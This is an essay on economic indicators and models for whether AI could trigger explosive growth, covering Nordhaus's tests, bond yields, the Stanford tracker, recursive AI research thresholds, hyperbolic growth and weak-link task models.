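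The figures for information capital are easier to interpret. If information capital earns 10% of income and its effective quantity grows by 12% a year, it should grow about 10.8% a year faster than output. After 2000, information-processing equipment grew only 3.9% a year faster than output and software 3.2%, and both had slowed since the 1960–1990 period. For computers alone, the figure fell from 21.1% a year in the 1990s to 6.3%. The model fails this test unless the statistics got much worse at measuring improvements in computers. But the figures stop in 2012, a decade before firms began building data centres for modern AI.

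### Real interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Nordhaus's prediction that it would fall to zero echoes John Maynard Keynes, who imagined so much capital accumulating that an additional unit would earn almost nothing. Nordhaus points out that Keynes considered only the case in which the elasticity of substitution is below one. He agrees with Keynes about the return on capital but reaches the opposite conclusion about the capital share.

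His own equations imply that the return rises steeply instead. Suppose that people save 20% of their income and 5% of capital wears out each year. In the first row of the table above, the number of machines grows by 3% a year, which requires each unit of capital to produce 0.4 units of output a year. Its owner receives 40% of that output, which is a return of 16% a year, or 11% after wear. In the second row, the number of machines grows by 15% a year, each unit of capital produces one unit of output, and the owner's return after wear is 75%. If older machines also lost 10% of their value a year to obsolescence, the return would still rise from 1% to 65%.

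Expectations could raise interest rates even earlier. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and may want to borrow. Lenders then have to be offered more before they will postpone spending. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish formalised this argument in a 2025 paper, and it is one of the reasons the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks interest rates. A standard version of the relationship is

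real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% a year and 21% when growth is 20%.

This makes bond yields attractive as a warning sign, because they depend on what investors expect and not on what has already happened. If investors could see a singularity coming, yields could rise while productivity and wages were still flat. But the signal is weak unless investors are fairly confident. The table gives the yield in two cases. In one, growth might jump from 2% to 20% after five years, and the bond lasts ten. In the other, it might jump after twenty years, and the bond lasts thirty:

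| Probability investors give the jump | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

The yield rises much less than proportionally with the probability of a singularity because a bond is worth most to savers if they aren't rich. If growth explodes, they will hardly need the money, so the bond's price depends mainly on its value if growth stays ordinary. A 10% chance of a singularity within five years would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the ten-year yield, and central banks and government borrowing often move yields by more than that. A singularity expected after the bond matures doesn't enter this calculation. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an early singularity, but they can't show that investors think a later one is unlikely.

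Yields might not rise even if investors expected a singularity. The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but workers who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. So do investors who are very unsure what will happen and want something safe. Expecting a catastrophe has the opposite effect, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see, so yields could rise without anyone expecting to get richer. Investors may also be wrong, in which case flat yields would only be evidence of what they believe.

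Wages and returns on capital are more informative together than separately. Nordhaus describes an argument by Herbert Simon that starts from the cost of producing one unit of output, which is the wage times the labour needed plus the gross return on capital times the capital needed. When better technology reduces the labour or capital needed, the cost falls below the price. Competing firms then bid for workers and capital until wages, returns or both rise enough to close the gap.

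If machines hold wages down, the gains from progress should appear in the return on capital. Slow wage growth alone is therefore compatible with a singularity in which machines replace people. But slow wage growth and low returns together are hard to reconcile with rapid progress of any kind, unless firms have enough market power to keep the gains as profit. A complete test would need the return on new investment, which bond yields measure only indirectly.

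### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab maintains a tracker of many of these series and updates it monthly. The tracker includes three of Nordhaus's six tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It leaves out the capital–output ratio, and it also leaves out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity growth because both are hard to estimate regularly. It also omits wages and the price of capital goods, which Nordhaus had already dropped in 2017.

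The latest reading, dated 1 July 2026, has six neutral indicators, four with mild evidence and two with strong evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present":

| Indicator | Rating | The lab's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
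| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively |
| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Capital share in electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest capital share of any industry, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at early-2000s levels |
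| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Growth of primary energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The two indicators that include suppliers are new. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 as capital income and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker pays $20 in wages and keeps $30 as capital income. Capital receives 40% of the income generated by the robot maker alone, but 50% of the full $100. If that second share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no human work anywhere in the chain, which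 is the loop that drives growth in Nordhaus's model.

Energy is on the list because the lab expects rapid growth to need a lot of energy, even if computers become more efficient. Nordhaus, however, thinks the energy needed per unit of output could fall as fast as output rises, in which case energy consumption could stay flat through a singularity. The evidence so far is slight. Electricity generation is growing a little faster than usual, but total energy consumption is not.

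To rate an indicator, the lab goes through these steps:

1. It converts shares into the logarithm of their odds, so that they have no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for departures from the line that last several periods.
3. It simulates many artificial histories from this line and fits a new line to each, which shows how uncertain the original line is.
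4. It projects each history beyond 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the indicator had only fluctuated around its 2010 level since.
5. It compares the average of the latest year with these projections. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence, one in the next 15% as mild evidence and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

The fourth step largely explains the two strong ratings. The lab asks whether an indicator is above its 2010 trend level, and a series that has kept rising will be. If the capital share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year from 2010, it would be about 7.5 points higher by 2026. If ordinary fluctuations could take it no more than 3 points above its 2010 level, it would have passed that limit by 2017 without any acceleration. The lab chose this method because it wants a persistent trend to count as evidence.

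In Nordhaus's model, the log odds of the capital share rise in a straight line as long as effective capital grows steadily, so the early approach to a singularity needn't break that trend. But the same straight line can appear in an economy that is only becoming more reliant on software, or whose firms are gaining market power. In Nordhaus's figures, software and research together rose from 1.5% of private assets in 1960 to 5.2% in 2012, and growth did not accelerate. A continuing trend therefore rules out that the process has stopped, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a coming singularity from another few decades like the last few.

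The method is stricter with series that had been falling. If productivity growth was declining before 2019, the line for 2010 lies above the most recent values, and growth has to exceed that line to count as evidence. This probably helps explain why the lab still rates productivity as neutral despite the pickup since 2023.

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about 20% of the indicators, or two to three of the twelve, would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six is more than that, and if the twelve were independent, six or more would get those ratings only about 2% of the time. But they are far from independent, because software enters two of them directly and also adds to capital income. The calculation also tests only the hypothesis, which nobody believes, that the economy has stayed as it was in 2010.

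Small movements can change the count too. In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong. By July, only the rating for the real interest rate had changed, and it had still been neutral in June. The lab's description of interest rates did not change, so the rate had probably just crossed the 80% line. The July update lists a working paper with more detail on the method as forthcoming.

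All four mild ratings could come from the AI investment boom. Companies building data centres would buy processors and software, use electricity and compete for loans whether or not their systems later replace much human work. Output growth and the two measures of productivity, which indicate what the economy gets from this investment, remain neutral.

The supply-chain indicator for electronics is more directly relevant to a singularity, because machines that make computers with little human help would raise it even if the rest of the economy had barely changed. High profits on AI chips should also raise it. But it is flat or slightly falling, which suggests that computer production still depends on people about as much as it used to.

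## Thresholds and hyperbolic growth: why the signs might come late

AI could take over most of the research that improves AI while people still do most other work. If a growth explosion begins that way, national statistics might look ordinary until a few years before it. The LessWrong commenter in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* stated this threshold argument briefly, and economists have since built models of it with measurable conditions. Other critics of Nordhaus argue that world growth has been accelerating for thousands of years along a hyperbola, a curve that looks nearly flat until its last few decades.

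### When AI research sustains itself

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement in AI software takes more work. But better AI lets a laboratory do more research with the same staff and computers. Progress accelerates by itself if the amount of research done rises faster than its difficulty. Suppose a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its training methods, and the next doubling takes 50% more research effort. If the better AI raises the laboratory's effective research effort by 60%, the next doubling takes less time than the last one, but if it raises effort by only 40%, the next doubling takes longer.

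Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition as an elasticity. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable system. Let E be the percentage by which new progress per year increases when A is 1% higher. With a constant number of researchers and computers, the growth rate of A falls over time if E is below one and rises if E is above one. In industries from farming to semiconductors, estimates of this elasticity are well below one, so firms have needed more and more researchers to keep up a steady pace. AI adds another feedback loop, because better algorithms produce more capable systems, which help to find better algorithms.

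The size of E matters as much as whether it exceeds one. Suppose A is tripling every year when the number of researchers and computers stops growing. If E is 0.9, A is only doubling every year by the end of five years. If E is 1.1, A is growing elevenfold a year by then, and the formula reaches infinity after nine years. If E is 1.5, the formula reaches infinity in less than two years. A loop that strengthens gradually would therefore give several years' warning in the pace of AI progress, though not necessarily in GDP.

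The intelligence explosion that Good predicted therefore doesn't happen if E stays below one, even when AI does all the research.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation with the data available in September 2026:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency.
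2. When efficiency rises by 1%, AI systems gain about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the experience of the AI company Anthropic. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

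The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% a point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than coding does, because researchers still have to run experiments on scarce computers.

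But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average since early 2025 would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain per point would be about twice as large and would pass the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would then be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. The threshold is higher if research effort has grown faster than they assume. That is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

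Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers know more about the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in their products. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If that happens, even the public record of AI progress might lag behind actual progress.

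Early warning would therefore have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A sustained rise in the pace of improvement, the share of spending on computers, and AI's share of advances would be a much earlier warning than a change in the capital share.

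### From better software to faster growth

Even a strong software loop need not cause an economic singularity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI systems might become extraordinarily good at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while getting only a little better at managing a hospital. AI research would then accelerate without accelerating economic output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected, on average, that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

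A software acceleration may also run out. AI can at most double the speed of code that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency. Some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs, so progress may depend on buying more chips. In an extreme version, a system's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is software efficiency and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing without more computing power.

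More output can pay for those computers, creating another feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output finances more research in all of them. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even when no single loop is strong enough alone. In their simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years.

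If that is right, output could look ordinary when AI research becomes fully automatic, even with the explosion only a few years away. But the simulation assumes full automation, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen. The same is true of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which gives a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Three years of recent AI progress, however, have not brought American economic growth anywhere near 20% a year.

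In their review *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough alone. This partly supports the sceptic, because machines would have to do a large part of ordinary production for growth to reach 20%, and national statistics would record it. A threshold could shorten the warning from decades to a few years, but could not easily eliminate it.

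### How slow growth fits a hyperbola

A loop with E above one has a simple mathematical form. The growth rate of A rises in proportion to A raised to the power E − 1, and it follows that

growth rate = 1 / (B × (T − t))

Here B is E − 1, t is the current year and T is now the year in which the formula reaches infinity. The same equation can describe the whole world economy, with world output in place of A. B then measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

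Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The simplest version reaches $500 trillion ten years before the explosion and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. Output thus rises about 61-fold as the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, which implies that B is about 0.56. That gives the following dates for two possible explosion years:

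| Growth rate of world output | Years before the explosion | Date, if T is 2047 | Date, if T is 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89 | 1958 | 2011 |
| 3% | 60 | 1987 | 2040 |
| 5% | 36 | 2011 | 2064 |
| 10% | 18 | 2029 | 2082 |
| 20% | 9 | 2038 | 2091 |

On the hyperbolic path to a singularity in 2100, the world economy grows by only 2.4% a year in 2026. Growth takes 20 years to rise from 2.0% to 2.6%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but later rises from 10% to 20% in nine years. An economist who extended the recent trend in a straight line would badly underestimate later growth. Slow growth today is therefore compatible with a singularity this century, as these critics say.

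Roodman shows that the curve is also a special case of standard growth models if technology grows through investment, as capital does. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Because each input has tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold the first time.

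### Roodman's forecast and the slowdown

Roodman added random shocks to this model, since history includes plagues and wars as well as inventions. Starting from world output in 2019, the fitted model puts the median year of the explosion at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and gives a one in 10^69 chance that the explosion never comes. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he contrasts this result with the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

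Roodman doesn't take that last number literally, and nobody else should. The range allows for random events and for imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. If there is a 30% chance that the equation no longer describes the economy, the chance of no explosion is something like 30%, however small the model's own estimate of that chance is.

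Recent growth is a good reason to doubt the equation. Roodman finds that the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily over the last 50 years than the model predicts, and that output has been low relative to its predictions at all four of his data points since 1990. On the simple curve to 2047, world output should have grown about two-and-a-half-fold between 2000 and 2019, or 5% a year, but it only doubled, growing about 3.7% a year. The curve also predicts growth of 6.6% in 2020 and 8.5% in 2026. Some of the actual growth came from poorer countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't continue indefinitely.

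A critic of Nordhaus can move the explosion to a later year, but a later date means that growth has not risen as the hyperbola predicted. On a hyperbola with B at 0.56, growth of 3% always puts the explosion 60 years away. If growth is still 3% ten years later, the predicted date is ten years later too. If growth has fallen to 2.5%, the explosion is 71 years away, and the predicted date is about 22 years later than it was a decade before. Slow growth that is rising slowly fits the hyperbola. Growth that stays flat for decades is evidence against it, and falling growth is stronger evidence. As the earlier figures showed, American productivity growth has mostly slowed since the 1950s.

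The random shocks allow for slow decades. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and thinks it is hard to know whether this one is permanent or will last a century or so. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the commenter who expects stagnation to continue criticises the model for ignoring how long such periods last. He thinks their influence fades over a few doublings of output. When output doubles every 20 years, a few doublings take most of a century.

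### Did acceleration depend on population?

A simpler explanation for the slowdown may be that people began having fewer children. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. When farmers learned to grow more food, the main result was more people, who had more ideas. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and better ideas let the land feed proportionally more people, then doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

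In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fits the same kind of curve using data up to 2023. He finds that population began to grow hyperbolically around 1700, on a path that would have reached infinity in 2030. The pattern lasted for more than two centuries but broke down about 60 years before that date. On that curve, population would have been growing by 14% a year in 2023, when the actual rate was about 1%.

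A simple model shows how much the change in fertility could matter. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by 0.4%, that 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%, and that a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.3%. Investment and research spending each take a constant share of output. The strengths of the loops add up, and growth accelerates by itself if the total is above one:

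| Economy | Through capital | Through population | Through research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population grows in step with output | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Population no longer responds to output | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Machines do all the work | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and including land, which the model leaves out, would lower all three totals. Still, the model shows how an economy's growth could accelerate for thousands of years and then stop accelerating. Once richer families no longer have more children, extra output still adds machines and research but no longer adds workers and inventors.

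This undermines the date of 2047, because Roodman's equation uses total output and doesn't treat population separately. The forum commenter considers the explanation plausible and would give weight to a model that does. But the last row of the table shows why long-run history is still relevant. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that a world economy doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. Factories can build machines much faster than families can raise children, so if machines could do the work of inventors and workers, the old loop could start again and run faster. However, we can't infer from population history when machines will be able to do that work.

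An accelerating loop also doesn't have to end in abundance. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy depletes as it grows, output in his simulation exploded and then collapsed. He takes his results mainly as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and that output could rise or fall by a very large amount.

### Growth in steps

Robin Hanson interpreted the same history differently in his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He described three long periods, based on hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period before a new one began, and each new period's growth rate was around a hundred times the previous one's. He suggested that if the pattern continued, another period could begin within about a century, with output doubling in days instead of years.

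Hanson's model supports the reply to Nordhaus better than a hyperbola does, because it predicts steady growth before a jump. If a new kind of production began at a millionth of world output and doubled every month, it would be only 0.4% of the size of the old economy after a year, but as large as everything else combined eight months later. National accounts, which statisticians publish quarterly and then revise, would give very little warning, though people working in the new industry would have noticed much earlier.

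Some evidence suggests that history did move in steps. When Roodman fitted his model only to data from before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a break with the earlier pattern, although the evidence is not overwhelming. In the summary of his technical paper, Roodman gives the nineteenth-century surge a p-value of about 0.1, which means that the model would produce a surprise at least that large about one time in ten. The early data are also very rough. His first two estimates are for 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so they can't show whether growth rose smoothly or suddenly in between.

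A more serious problem is that three periods contain only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. We can calculate an average jump and an average waiting time from two examples, but we can hardly tell whether either average is typical. The transitions also had different causes, and neither involved machines that could do research.

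## Bottlenecks and delayed gains: why growth can stay flat while automation advances

Machines could take over most of an economy's work for a century or more without raising growth or capital's share of income. This can happen if people still do some tasks that are essential to production, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links. We can then infer from slow growth that some bottlenecks remain, but not how soon machines will remove them.

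### Tasks that need one another

The economist Joseph Zeira published the simplest model of this kind in 1998. Workers do every task at first, and machines take over one task after another. As Aghion, Jones and Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, capital's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. In the long run, output per worker grows at

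g / (1 − capital share)

where g is the growth rate of TFP. If g is 1%, output per worker grows by 1.7% a year when machines do 40% of the work and by 5% when they do 80%. This model suits the sceptic, because every step of automation raises both growth and the capital share.

Machines have been replacing people since the spinning jenny, yet American growth and the capital share were fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. To fit this history, Aghion and his co-authors assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

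Suppose machines do a fraction b of the tasks and people do the rest. If K machines divide evenly among their tasks, each task gets K/b of them, and each human task gets L/(1 − b) workers. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output is

1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

The formula works like the average speed of a journey. Someone who drives the first half of the distance at 60 km an hour and the second half at 30 averages 40. As long as they drive the second half at 30, their average stays below 60 however fast they drive the first. Capital's share of income is the first term in the brackets divided by the sum of both terms.

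Here is one path such an economy could take with a constant number of workers (L = 1):

| Year | Tasks that machines do | Machines | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 85 | 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 150 | 90% | 81 | 50 | 50% |
| 215 | 95% | 361 | 200 | 50% |

In each of the first 150 years, machines take over about 1.1% of the tasks that people still do. Output grows at a constant rate of about 2.2% a year, rising 25-fold over the period. The capital share stays constant because two effects cancel out. As machines multiply, the things they make become cheaper, which lowers capital's share, but each newly automated task raises it.

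Now suppose that in year 150 machines become able to do the last tenth of the tasks. Output then equals K, so it jumps from 50 to 81 and stays proportional to capital, and the capital share rises to 100%. The trends in growth and income shares over the previous 150 years would have given no sign of this.

### Where the machines come from

The table assumes that the number of machines rises 81-fold in 150 years. Output rises 25-fold, so capital per unit of output roughly triples. If 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy has to invest just under 5% of its output at the start and about 12% by year 150. Alternatively, it could invest a steadier share and get better machines for its money. The official US ratio of capital to output has been falling slowly, so the example can describe the United States only if the official figures miss much of the improvement in machines.

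Investment also determines how fast the economy grows after full automation. If the economy keeps investing 12% of its output, the stock of machines grows by 12 − 5 = 7% a year, and so does output. That is very fast but well below Nordhaus's 20% threshold. To reach it, the economy would have to invest a quarter of its output, or the machines would have to keep improving. If machines keep improving, growth rises without limit, as in the two-input model when capital earns nearly all income.

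The capital share can also stay flat without fine-tuning the balance between automation and investment. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy with a constant investment rate in which machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The capital share started at zero and settled at around one-third, while growth was steady. This result requires that automation not be too fast for the rate of investment and that there be no other technical progress.

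In a simulation that added steady improvement in technology and set the pace of automation to keep the capital share constant, growth accelerated for 150 years. In a third simulation, thirty-year periods of automation alternated with thirty-year pauses, and at one point the economy had a high capital share and slow growth, much like the United States in recent years. The same model can produce almost any pairing of growth and the capital share, depending on how automation and other progress combine.

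### What is left of the sceptic's premises

In the example, productivity growth does not accelerate and the capital share does not climb towards 100% while the share of tasks done by machines rises from half to nine-tenths. The sceptic expects both to happen decades before a singularity. Anyone who extrapolated the capital share in a straight line in year 149 would conclude that it would never reach 80%.

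The example also weakens the case against a singularity that rests on low estimates of the elasticity of substitution. In Nordhaus's two-input model, better computers eventually stop mattering if the elasticity is below one. The task model also keeps the elasticity below one, but output still becomes proportional to capital once machines can do every task, because a low elasticity makes people essential only while some tasks need them.

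Bottlenecks can hide automation for a very long time, but its final stage would come without warning only if machines took over the last tenth of the tasks almost all at once. Suppose instead that machines take over half of those tasks in ten years, so that b rises from 0.9 to 0.95, while the economy keeps investing 12% of its output. Output would then nearly double, growing by about 7% a year, and the capital share would rise from 50% to roughly 75%. Both changes would be obvious.

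The last jobs could be automated almost all at once. A machine able to learn any job might take over nursing and plumbing within a few years of each other, and an AI system is easy to copy once it exists. But firms would still have to build the robots and persuade customers and regulators to accept them, so gradual automation is more likely.

### The limits that weak links impose

Lasting bottlenecks could also prevent a singularity. At b = 0.9 in the example, output can't exceed 100 with one unit of labour, however many machines there are. Output is already 50 in year 150, so adding unlimited machines would at most double it. An observer who sees slow growth can't tell whether the last tenth of tasks will soon be automated or will always need human labour.

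Some bottlenecks might outlast the need for human workers. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants improved only modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If electricity is essential, even an economy with a superintelligence may grow only as fast as it learns to generate more power. New ideas may also run out, however fast machines search for them.

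In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) try to measure how strongly weak links have held back the American economy. Jones also co-developed the earlier model. He and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. For private business as a whole, they put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the capital share rose from 35% to 42%. If those estimates are roughly right, the United States has already experienced something like the worked example.

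They also find that machines have improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth depended on moving more tasks onto these fast-improving machines. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost, even with modern machines doing the tasks already automated by then.

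This depends heavily on a chatbot's judgement. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and when they halve the estimated pace of automation, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1. Their assumption that tasks replace one another poorly has better support. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and most estimates for capital and labour are below one. Computers' share of private business income also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If an input becomes vastly more plentiful and its owners earn a smaller share of income, it can't be replacing other inputs very easily.

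Weak links limit what even perfect automation of one activity can achieve. Suppose an activity accounts for a share s of income and machines become infinitely productive at it, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution σ, output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti guess that cognitive work that AI could do remotely accounts for a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5. Even the larger gain, spread over ten years, would add only about 4 percentage points to annual growth, and the boost would end after those ten years.

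These figures leave out what displaced workers would do next. If all the resources the automated third had used could move to the remaining two-thirds, the gain with σ at 0.5 would be 125% instead of 50%. Some surely could, since a former accountant can learn to care for patients. How quickly people can retrain therefore matters almost as much as what machines can do.

### Slow and fast versions of the same future

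Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which machines also take over the production of ideas. They run it once with machines improving as they have in private business and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as those in the computer industry:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
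| Growth in 2030 | Little changed | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | Little changed | 9.6% |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | Income already infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slow version, they compare three endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes in the first case and eventually falls to around 0.5% in the second. Yet the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. In all three, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth, so one can't tell from it which ending is coming.

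This is good evidence for the critics' claim that flat data can be uninformative, but the paths are indistinguishable only when the explosion comes after 2100. In the version with an explosion around 2060, growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, and passes 6% by 2030. To keep the 2060 date and still explain today's slow growth, a critic has to suppose that machines will start improving at the pace this version assumes, but later, and then improve even faster to make up for the lost years.

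The results are also sensitive to a number that measures how strongly ideas, machines and output feed one another. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 0.95. At that value, in the third case of the slow version, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, almost Nordhaus's threshold, though only after a very long time. At 0.90 the eventual growth rate would be 9%, and above 1 growth explodes, but nobody can measure the number precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

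AI forecasters mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites 13% growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March draft, but expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the larger disagreement to economists taking weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His example is a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

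### When machines can do everything

Full automation would remove these limits, but economists disagree about how fast output would then grow. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to grow indefinitely, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy or food, while supplementary work includes hospitality and live performance. He shows that if AI can in principle do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep much of the supplementary work, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

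This distinction matters for Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic outcome. In their model every task is a bottleneck, so leaving 3% of tasks to humans is enough to stop growth from taking off. The economy could keep growing if humans were still needed only for football matches and handmade pottery, but not if they were also needed to repair the power grid.

In Restrepo's model, output after automation grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, growth is faster by a constant factor, because better technology makes each computer more productive. He concludes that growth need not explode unless computing power does.

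By Nordhaus's measure, though, ordinary growth in computing would be enough. Restrepo reports that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growing that fast would pass the 20% threshold without exploding in the mathematical sense. Restrepo's conclusion is more reassuring for physical work, where computing power means a combination of computers and energy. If that combination grew by only 3% a year, output would grow by 3%, or by about 4% with automated research.

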